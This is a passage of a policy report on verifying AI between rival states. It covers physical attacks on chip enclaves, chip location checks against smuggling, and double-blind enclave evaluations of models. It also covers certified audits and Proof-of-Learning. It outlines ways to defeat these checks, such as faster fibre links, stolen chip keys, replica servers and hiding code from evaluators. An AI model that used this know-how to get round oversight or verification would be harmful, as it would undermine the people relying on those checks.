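Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fix. Nvidia's own threat model also excludes physical attacks. A software update could not remove the weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel and AMD would have to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so servers already in use will remain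 vulnerable.

AMD disclosed another physical attack on 11 August 2026. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says an attacker might be able to run their own code on the security processor that protects AMD's enclaves. AMD considers this attack out of scope too, but it had already begun releasing updates in November 2025. A verifier can therefore require the repaired firmware before it releases a key, though no such requirement would help against TEE.fail.

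### When a state owns the building

The cloud threat model assumes that a customer distrusts the provider's administrators and software but can rely on the provider not to attack the hardware. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that the customer is therefore usually trusting and distrusting the same company. This assumption can be reasonable for a commercial cloud, because a provider caught attaching devices to its customers' servers could lose its whole business, and several employees would have to keep the attack secret.

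These restraints are much weaker for a state. B's intelligence service could decide who enters the building, classify the operation and punish anyone who revealed it. It could take its time, practise on identical servers bought elsewhere, and replace any machine it damaged. The H100's designers considered it impractical to open the chip package and read the unencrypted weights inside, but a well-funded state laboratory might manage it.

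B also needs to succeed only once, because it can then copy the decrypted weights indefinitely. If B tampers with one of its 500 servers and A's inspectors examine 50 at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of examining that server. Even then they might find nothing, since B could have removed the equipment it used.

Intel has proposed a partial remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would help customers avoid machines whose operator is unknown, but it would not protect A from B, because the operator signing the statement would be B or a company under its authority.

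RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, for the most dangerous models, are meant to withstand state attackers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires enclaves at these levels to include protection against physical attack. Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude such attacks from their products' threat models, so the products do not meet this requirement unless the building has additional protection.

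A could station its own guards at the data centre, or place the servers in a third country that both sides trust. Its protection would then depend on the guards or the host country as well as on the chips. Without such arrangements, A should share only models that it could tolerate losing to B. Attestation would still make theft harder for a foreign hacker or a dishonest administrator who had never touched the hardware. An ally may worry more about those thieves than about its own government.

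### What both sides still have to trust

Even if nobody attacks the hardware, A and B must trust Nvidia as the chip's designer. A flaw or a deliberate weakness in the design could let someone read the enclave while every report looked normal. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. Gu and colleagues could modify only one part of Nvidia's system, because the rest was closed. The conference version of their study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system proprietary and difficult to inspect.

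They also have to trust the factories where the chips are made and receive their keys. Someone who copied a GPU's permanent key there could make another device impersonate it. Anyone who controlled the certificate service could certify a fake chip. Whoever controls the reference values could add the hash of malicious firmware to the approved list, and A's key server would accept that firmware. The processor has its own design, keys and reference values, so they have to trust Intel or AMD in the same ways.

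If A is the United States, these companies are subject to its laws, which B may regard as a reason to distrust them. The Ritual essay argues that the American government could secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate, and perhaps a chipmaker to hand over keys, though it acknowledges that the second possibility is speculative.

A more ordinary risk is that Nvidia could withdraw service. If the US government ordered Nvidia to revoke the certificates of B's GPUs, a key server that checked for revocation would not unlock the model at the next restart. B could keep copies of the reference values and run its own verifier, but it could not make A's server release a key.

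### Whether Chinese accelerators offer the same

Nvidia lists the H20 and H800, two versions of its Hopper chips made for and sold in China, among the hardware that supports confidential computing. A Chinese operator could use attestation from these chips to prove something to a foreign partner, but both sides would have to trust Nvidia's keys.

The public evidence is weaker for Chinese-designed chips. In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a system that protects models and data on the company's Ascend AI chips and provides attestation. They tested it with versions of Meta's Llama and reported little slowdown. This suggests that Ascend chips could support comparable protection, but it does not show that a foreign government can check an Ascend chip bought today. To do so, the government would need certificates, signed reference values, and a way to learn about stolen keys, all of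 which it has for Nvidia's chips. The Chinese company Hygon also sells processors that can run confidential virtual machines, but this protection covers the processor's memory and does not by itself extend to another company's AI chip.

Even a full Chinese equivalent would leave the political difficulty in place, because the United States would have to trust Huawei's design and keys as China now has to trust Nvidia's. A chip acceptable to both sides would probably need a design that both could inspect and some way to confirm that the factory had followed it.

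### Chips that would enforce rules

Today's attestation lets A withhold a key, but it does not restrict what else B does with its hardware. B can switch off confidential mode and train its own model on the same GPUs. A's key server would not release the key to A's model, but the GPUs would otherwise work normally.

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would let future chips enforce agreed rules themselves. Their design adds a separate processor that monitors how an AI chip is used and can block activity that breaks the rules. A protective enclosure around both would detect tampering and could respond by disabling the chip. The rules might, for example, limit the size of a training run or require a safety test before a model can operate. The designers want the system to be open source so that rival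 states can inspect it, and want the parties to be able to update the rules.

The enclosure is meant to address the weakness that TEE.fail exposed. Banks already use small security devices that erase their keys when someone tries to open them, but an AI chip is much harder to enclose. The B300s in Nvidia's benchmark had a power limit of 1,100 watts each, and cooling equipment and very fast data connections would have to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. A state could also spend years trying to defeat the enclosure, with many chips to practise on.

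The 2025 proposal only set out technical options, so flexHEG belongs in the "designed only" category. Some of its parts exist separately, but an AI chip that combines them and withstands a state's attempts to open it would be much harder to build than the confidential computing hardware on sale today. FlexHEG also wouldn't cover the chips that states already own, unless the states agreed to replace them or fit enclosures around them.

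The power to update the rules would need its own safeguards. If A alone could change them, it could disable B's chips during a dispute. The two states could require that both sign every change, but then either could block an urgent repair.

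## Chip location checks and China's objection to Nvidia's H20

An attestation report identifies a chip and its software but doesn't show where the chip is. In the running example, A wants to know that the servers holding its model are still in B. The United States also wants to know where chips are, because it restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

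GPS is a poor way to check a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and that attackers can fake them. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

### How response time limits distance

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and records how long the chip takes to sign it with its secret key and return it. As with an attestation report, the random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance.

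No signal can travel faster than light. If *t* is the time for the round trip, *c* is the speed of light and *d* is the distance to the chip, then:

d ≤ ct/2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

d ≤ 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres

In practice the chip is nearer. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. Cables also follow indirect routes, and the chip and the network equipment add processing time. If processing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 600 kilometres away.

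The result is a maximum distance from the server, not an exact location. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be anywhere within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since a congested network can delay the reply of even a nearby chip. A maximum distance can be enough for export controls. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A 20-millisecond reply would not rule out Hainan, but it would not be evidence of smuggling either.

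If several landmark servers are used, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can also estimate the chip's most likely position from the combined delays. That estimate requires assumptions about the network, unlike the circles, which depend only on the speed of light and the secrecy of the chip's key.

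A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A verifier that wants a tighter limit on the chip's distance may assume that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, which an owner can exceed. Suppose the verifier knows from experience that a 10-millisecond reply usually comes from within 500 kilometres. A chip 1,000 kilometres away could reply just as quickly over a private, nearly straight fibre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists such connections among the ways to fake a location, along with taking control of a landmark server.

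Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could also put it in another device near the landmark server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware traits instead. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network. A chip that does not reply may be broken, in a warehouse or in a smuggler's data centre.

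### What CSET concluded

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the options in September 2026 by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and response-time checks met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the data centre | Show them replicas |
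| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in selected chips | Swap the serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Inspectors watch a live video | Stage or fake the video |
| Inventory software | The owner's systems report which chips they have | Report false data |
| GPS | The chip receives satellite signals | Fake the signals |
| Network topology | The verifier studies which networks the chip connects to | Disguise the connections |
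| Response time | The chip answers trusted servers | Use a faster connection or a stolen key |

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks in any of them, according to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips, but it does not include investigating suspicious results. The estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which employs Grunewald and was an early advocate of the idea.

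CSET is more cautious than Avellar and Grunewald, who rate the method's effectiveness as high. It expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but often not two data centres in the same city. In the running example, B could move a server from the agreed building to a government laboratory across town, where its engineers could attack the hardware, and the location check would not detect the move.

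Inspectors would therefore still have to visit some sites, and owners can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors could guard against this by having chips sign a challenge in front of them.

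CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, let companies choose their own methods and impose a standard only after a trial period. It also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

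### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to include in the annual defence bill. It had not become law by 5 December. McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures before the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

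The Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement, and could choose among response-time checks, inspections and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version refers to "periodic" inspections, which owners might be able to predict and prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound because predictable inspections are easier to evade.

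The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, citing MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

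In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips. The tool uses server data and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States to use the tool.

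Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but the software has not been shown to withstand tampering by a state that controls the chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not said what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that are available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H20 and H200. Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that check them, which is the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

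### China's summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The United States restricted the chip in April 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, but agreed in July to let sales resume. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in the chip.

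Beijing's suspicion drew on public statements by Americans. Earlier that year, Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he was also planning a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. This gave Beijing a reason to ask about the H20, though it did not show that the chip had either function.

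Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The denial served Nvidia's interests, since the company wanted to sell chips in China and avoid new US requirements. Days after the summons, a senior American official said there was discussion of "software or physical changes" that would improve tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

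The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American chips with its own. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Fear of tracking may be one reason, but China also wants customers for its own chipmakers, so its caution does not show how seriously it took the alleged risk.

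### When one side controls the check

A location check and a remote shut-off are different functions, but they can use much of the same machinery. Both can rely on a secret key in the chip, firmware that the manufacturer can update, and regular contact with a trusted server. A single extra rule would turn the check into a shut-off:

stop working if no approved server has replied for 30 days

B would find it hard to tell whether the firmware contained such a rule, because Nvidia keeps most of its design secret. Inspecting the chip at delivery would not be enough either. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a manufacturer could add location checks later through a firmware update, and developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. Even if Nvidia's denial were true of every H20 it had sold, China could still worry about the next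 update. B could refuse updates, but it would then miss fixes for security flaws.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. It does not prevent a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified licence before it could connect.

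Even a check with no shut-off shows A roughly where B's chips are and how many are running, which B may not want to reveal about its military data centres. Transformer points out that the method does not expose the data a chip is processing, but B would have to trust Nvidia that the firmware sends only the signed reply.

An American company controls the root of trust, including the keys, the firmware and the landmark servers, which is why A can rely on the result and B distrusts it. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risks of American tracking and shut-off powers, a question that also matters to allies.

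The two states could share some of this control. Each could run its own landmark servers and receive every reply, and new firmware could require both states' signatures. B would still need to know that the chip worked this way, so some proposals for monitoring rival states' data centres use hardware that both sides can inspect.

### Why location does not identify the user

A chip can stay where its export licence requires while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check based on response time would give the same result in both cases, because response time depends on the distance to the chip, not to its user.

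In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on this kind of remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the rule uses the same scale as earlier export controls, on which an H100 scores about 15,800, the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

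The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in countries under American arms embargoes. A location check can help enforce the limits on where chips go, but the limits on remote use depend on company records and where a customer is headquartered.

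Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard those records can be to interpret. McGuire recounts that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips after Alibaba, a Chinese company, committed to being its main customer. Suppliers did not need a licence to ship to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper. American investigators are now trying to determine whether it was a Chinese shell company and how many of its chips ended up in China. Location checks could help find any chips that had moved there, but would not have revealed that a Chinese company was using the ones that stayed in Southeast Asia.

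Before allocating chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much computing power each one needs, according to a report in The Information that Faisal summarises. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check such information against the computing power cloud companies actually provide. An auditor might then notice that a small company was renting thousands of GPUs, but would still have to find out who was behind the company.

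## The secure enclave pilot by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic

Location checks and customer lists help show who is using a model, but not what it can do. If a developer keeps the weights private, a government needs the developer's cooperation to test the model, and each side has information it wants to keep secret from the other.

The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them, its next model could score well from memorized answers. Some questions are also dangerous to share. A government that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to write questions about the hardest steps, and it may not want a foreign company to read them.

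The developer wants to protect the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that developers may withhold them even from some of their own staff.

Usually the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's normal interface, and the developer promises by contract not to record them. The evaluator cannot check that the developer keeps this promise. With a secure enclave, each side instead sends its secret to a sealed machine that releases only the result.

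### How the 2024 pilot worked

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a secure enclave pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot as the first practical test they know of in which two organisations used an H100 enclave to evaluate an AI model.

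Both sides used public stand-ins for their confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of its tests.

Each organisation set up its own servers with PySyft, OpenMined's software for managing requests to use private data. The enclave was on a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined an H100 with an AMD processor. The evaluation had five steps:

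1. Each side put its model or dataset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and submitted it with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
3. Both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval.
4. Their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections.
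5. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher, deleted the remaining data and shut down.

The review in step 3 is essential because an enclave only stops outsiders from reading its memory. If the approved code copied the weights into the results, the enclave would send them out. One safeguard is to limit the size of the result. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers to 500 questions, there are 501 possible results, which can carry at most:

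log₂(501) ≈ 9 bits

The 200-gigabyte model in the running example contains 1.6 trillion bits, so an evaluator could not steal it through its scores.

### What the pilot found

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should concentrate on shortening the steps done by people. They also meant to assess how long each organisation needed to authorise its participation in the pilot, but gave no figure.

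Participants had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The pilot left some security problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. A larger model would need many GPUs, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about its design.

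The pilot used a tiny model and five questions, so it could not show whether the method would work for a real evaluation. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot "did not accomplish the central milestone" of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

### Google's trials in 2026

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it had reached this milestone with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the trials "double-blind" because the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

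One evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used questions from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons that no model had previously processed. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. In Singapore's trial, a government body tested a foreign company's closed model while each side kept its secrets. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and neither trial was a test before release because the model had been public for about a year.

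*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details but no scores, so the trials are evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google, and the others belong to the organisations that took part. Google most wanted to address the problem of leaked test questions, and the paper cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

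The 2026 procedure also lets each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave. But rewriting Gemini to use only these operations would have taken too much work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of Google's code, and the software could not check the hidden parts, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

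Google also ran both the cloud that hosted the enclave and the services that signed and verified its attestation report. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In these trials, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions. They also say that a provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors cast doubt on this. The evaluators were therefore well protected against their questions accidentally ending up in Google's logs, but less well against Google deliberately trying to read them.

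Neither trial involved two governments. Government institutes do run joint tests, and Singapore AISI (2026) describes one with its Korean counterpart on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine tasks. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent. Institutes willing to share their methods have less need for an enclave. CAISI, the American institute, is also working with OpenMined on ways to evaluate models without exposing private data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

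### Attestable Audits

The evaluator in the 2024 pilot received a result, but a third country would also want proof that the result was genuine. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge that produces a public certificate. It works in three stages:

- **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave compresses it and certifies that the small version came from the large one.
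- **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed certificate in a public log.
- **Use.** When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the certificate, and refuses to run it if not.

The certificate is a signature, made with the hardware vendor's key, that covers:

(hash of the model, hash of the test code and questions, score, hash of the enclave's software)

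A reader can confirm which model the auditor tested without seeing the weights or the questions. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix signs the hashes but publishes the score separately, so a real system would have to include the score in the signed data.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (article summaries) and ToxicChat (whether the model gives toxic answers). They used an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and had to compress the model's weights to four bits each. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

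| | Enclave, compressed model | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself had little effect on the scores. The compressed model scored 52.6 per cent on MMLU when run outside the enclave on the same number of processor cores.

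The prototype was very slow. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues say it costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their own prices imply a larger figure:

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

The figure of 21.7 matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the enclave roughly doubles that. Most of the extra cost comes from not having a GPU, and an enclave with one would avoid that part. The researchers expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, but later measurements of Nvidia's confidential mode suggest that this estimate was too high.

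Rival states might not trust the same hardware vendor. The paper suggests running the audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that each reader can rely on the certificate they trust. In the running example, A could rely on an American chip and B on a Chinese one. But the weights and the questions would then be on both machines, and a flaw in either could expose them.

### What a certified score establishes

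If the hardware is sound, the certificate shows that a particular program tested a particular model and produced a particular score, but not whether the test was any good. In the ToxicChat test, a small classifier labelled answers as toxic or not, and the certificate would be valid even if the classifier was often wrong. Someone who cannot see the questions also has to trust the people who chose them. In the Cambridge design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions beforehand.

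A certificate does not remove chance from the result either. For a toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent in 500 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

2 × √(0.024 × 0.976 / 500) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The difference between the enclave's 2.4 per cent and the GPU's 2.6 per cent is a single answer.

A developer could also have several versions certified and publicise only the best. *Double Blind Evals* cites a finding that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published the top scorer. A public log would expose this if it recorded every audit.

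The deployed model may also differ from the tested one. In the Cambridge design, the score is for the compressed model, and the 7.5-point gap on MMLU shows that the full model can behave differently. The Gemini trials covered only the copy in the enclave, so the public has to trust that Google's normal service runs the same model. Attestation of the deployed system could confirm that it matches the tested one if it covered the model's filters and standing instructions as well as its weights.

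### Tests that need more than a fixed list of questions

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. A task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted their three levels of access in its own report. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe them as follows:

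| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune the model |
| AL3, white-box | The weights, architecture, internal activity and training data, with full documentation |

In the trials, the enclave held the weights, but the evaluators only asked questions and received results, which is roughly AL1. A fixed benchmark suits this arrangement because both sides can approve all the code in advance.

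Red-teaming is harder to do in the enclave. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and choose each prompt based on the previous answer. If agreeing on each round took as long as it did for the 2024 evaluation, 20 rounds would take about nine hours. The two sides could instead approve a chat program once and let the testers type whatever they liked, but then the developer could not see whether the testers were misusing the model or collecting answers to train a copy. Hacking agents are also harder to test, because the agent needs a network to attack and the enclave is supposed to block outside connections. The evaluators would have to build a simulated network inside it.

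*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting another language model in the enclave as the auditor. This model could adapt its questions without any person seeing the developer's secrets, but both sides would have to trust it to audit properly. Because its weights are public, the developer could also practise misleading an identical copy.

Inspecting a model's internal activity creates a different risk, because the measurements can reveal the weights. Many of a model's calculations have the form:

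y = Wx

Here *x* is a list of numbers entering part of a layer, *W* is a grid of weights, and *y* is the list that comes out. Someone who sees *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. If *x* contains 8,192 numbers, 8,192 independent examples are enough, and a few long documents could supply them. An enclave that allowed this kind of inspection would therefore need to limit which measurements evaluators could take out of it.

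*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would give evaluators useful measurements without the raw weights, and a controlled channel for releasing the results. It finds that the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface. This kind of inspection is therefore at the "designed only" stage, while enclave evaluation with fixed questions is at the "piloted" stage.

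### Contracts, supervised visits and copies of the weights

With support from Google, the RUSI task force consulted 39 experts on how developers could give outsiders secure access to their models. Its report covers access for evaluation companies and independent researchers, not governments. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access overall, but finds some risk at every level. Even someone who can only ask the model questions might use the answers to train an imitation of it.

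Besides enclaves, the protections the task force recommends include vetting evaluators, recording their sessions, making their passwords expire automatically, and having them work in an environment from which they cannot export data. A developer could combine several of these by inviting evaluators to its premises to use its machines under supervision. This would suit red-teaming and inspecting a model's internals, because the evaluators could change their approach as they worked. But the task force's controls mainly protect the developer, which could see every question the evaluators asked in a recorded session.

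The developer could also give evaluators a copy of the weights, which would let them run any test in private. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interface, with a contract | The developer will not keep the questions, and is running the model it named | The evaluator will not misuse the answers |
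| Supervised visit | The same, since the developer owns the machines | Visitors will not smuggle anything out |
| Copy of the weights | The developer sent the right file | The evaluator will neither leak the weights nor let anyone steal them |
| Enclave | The chips, the approved software and whoever controls the building | The same, and that the approved code does not leak the weights |

Every arrangement requires the developer's consent, which the British institute did not get for Mythos 5.1 before its release.

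When states distrust each other, it matters a lot who hosts the enclave, because the host could attack the hardware. If B hosted it, A could permanently lose control of its weights, whereas B would risk only its questions if A hosted it. B could write new questions, although this would be expensive and A would still have learned what B was worried about. The potential loss is therefore usually smaller if A hosts the enclave. If the questions contain dangerous secrets, the two states could use a site they guard jointly.

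## Proof-of-Learning and checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Testing a model in an enclave shows how it behaves, but not how its developer trained it. The most direct way to check a declared training history is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. Repeating a leading model's training would cost about as much as the original run, so researchers have looked for ways to check a run by repeating only parts of it.

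### The 2021 scheme

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a scheme to help developers prove that they had trained a disputed model, and to let companies check training work that they had paid others to do. In the running example, it would work like this:

1. A's developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals during training.
2. It records which examples it used in each step, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
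3. It encrypts this record so that only B can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date, which commits the developer to it.
4. B chooses some segments, the stretches of training between one checkpoint and the next, and asks for the data used in them.
5. B checks the data against the hashes, loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the developer's next checkpoint.

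B accepts a segment if:

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here *W* is the developer's checkpoint at the end of the segment, *W′* is B's own result, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and *δ* is the tolerance.

B also has to check the weights the run started from. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from unusually lucky random weights. B therefore uses a statistical test to check whether the initial weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, it has to supply a record for that model too.

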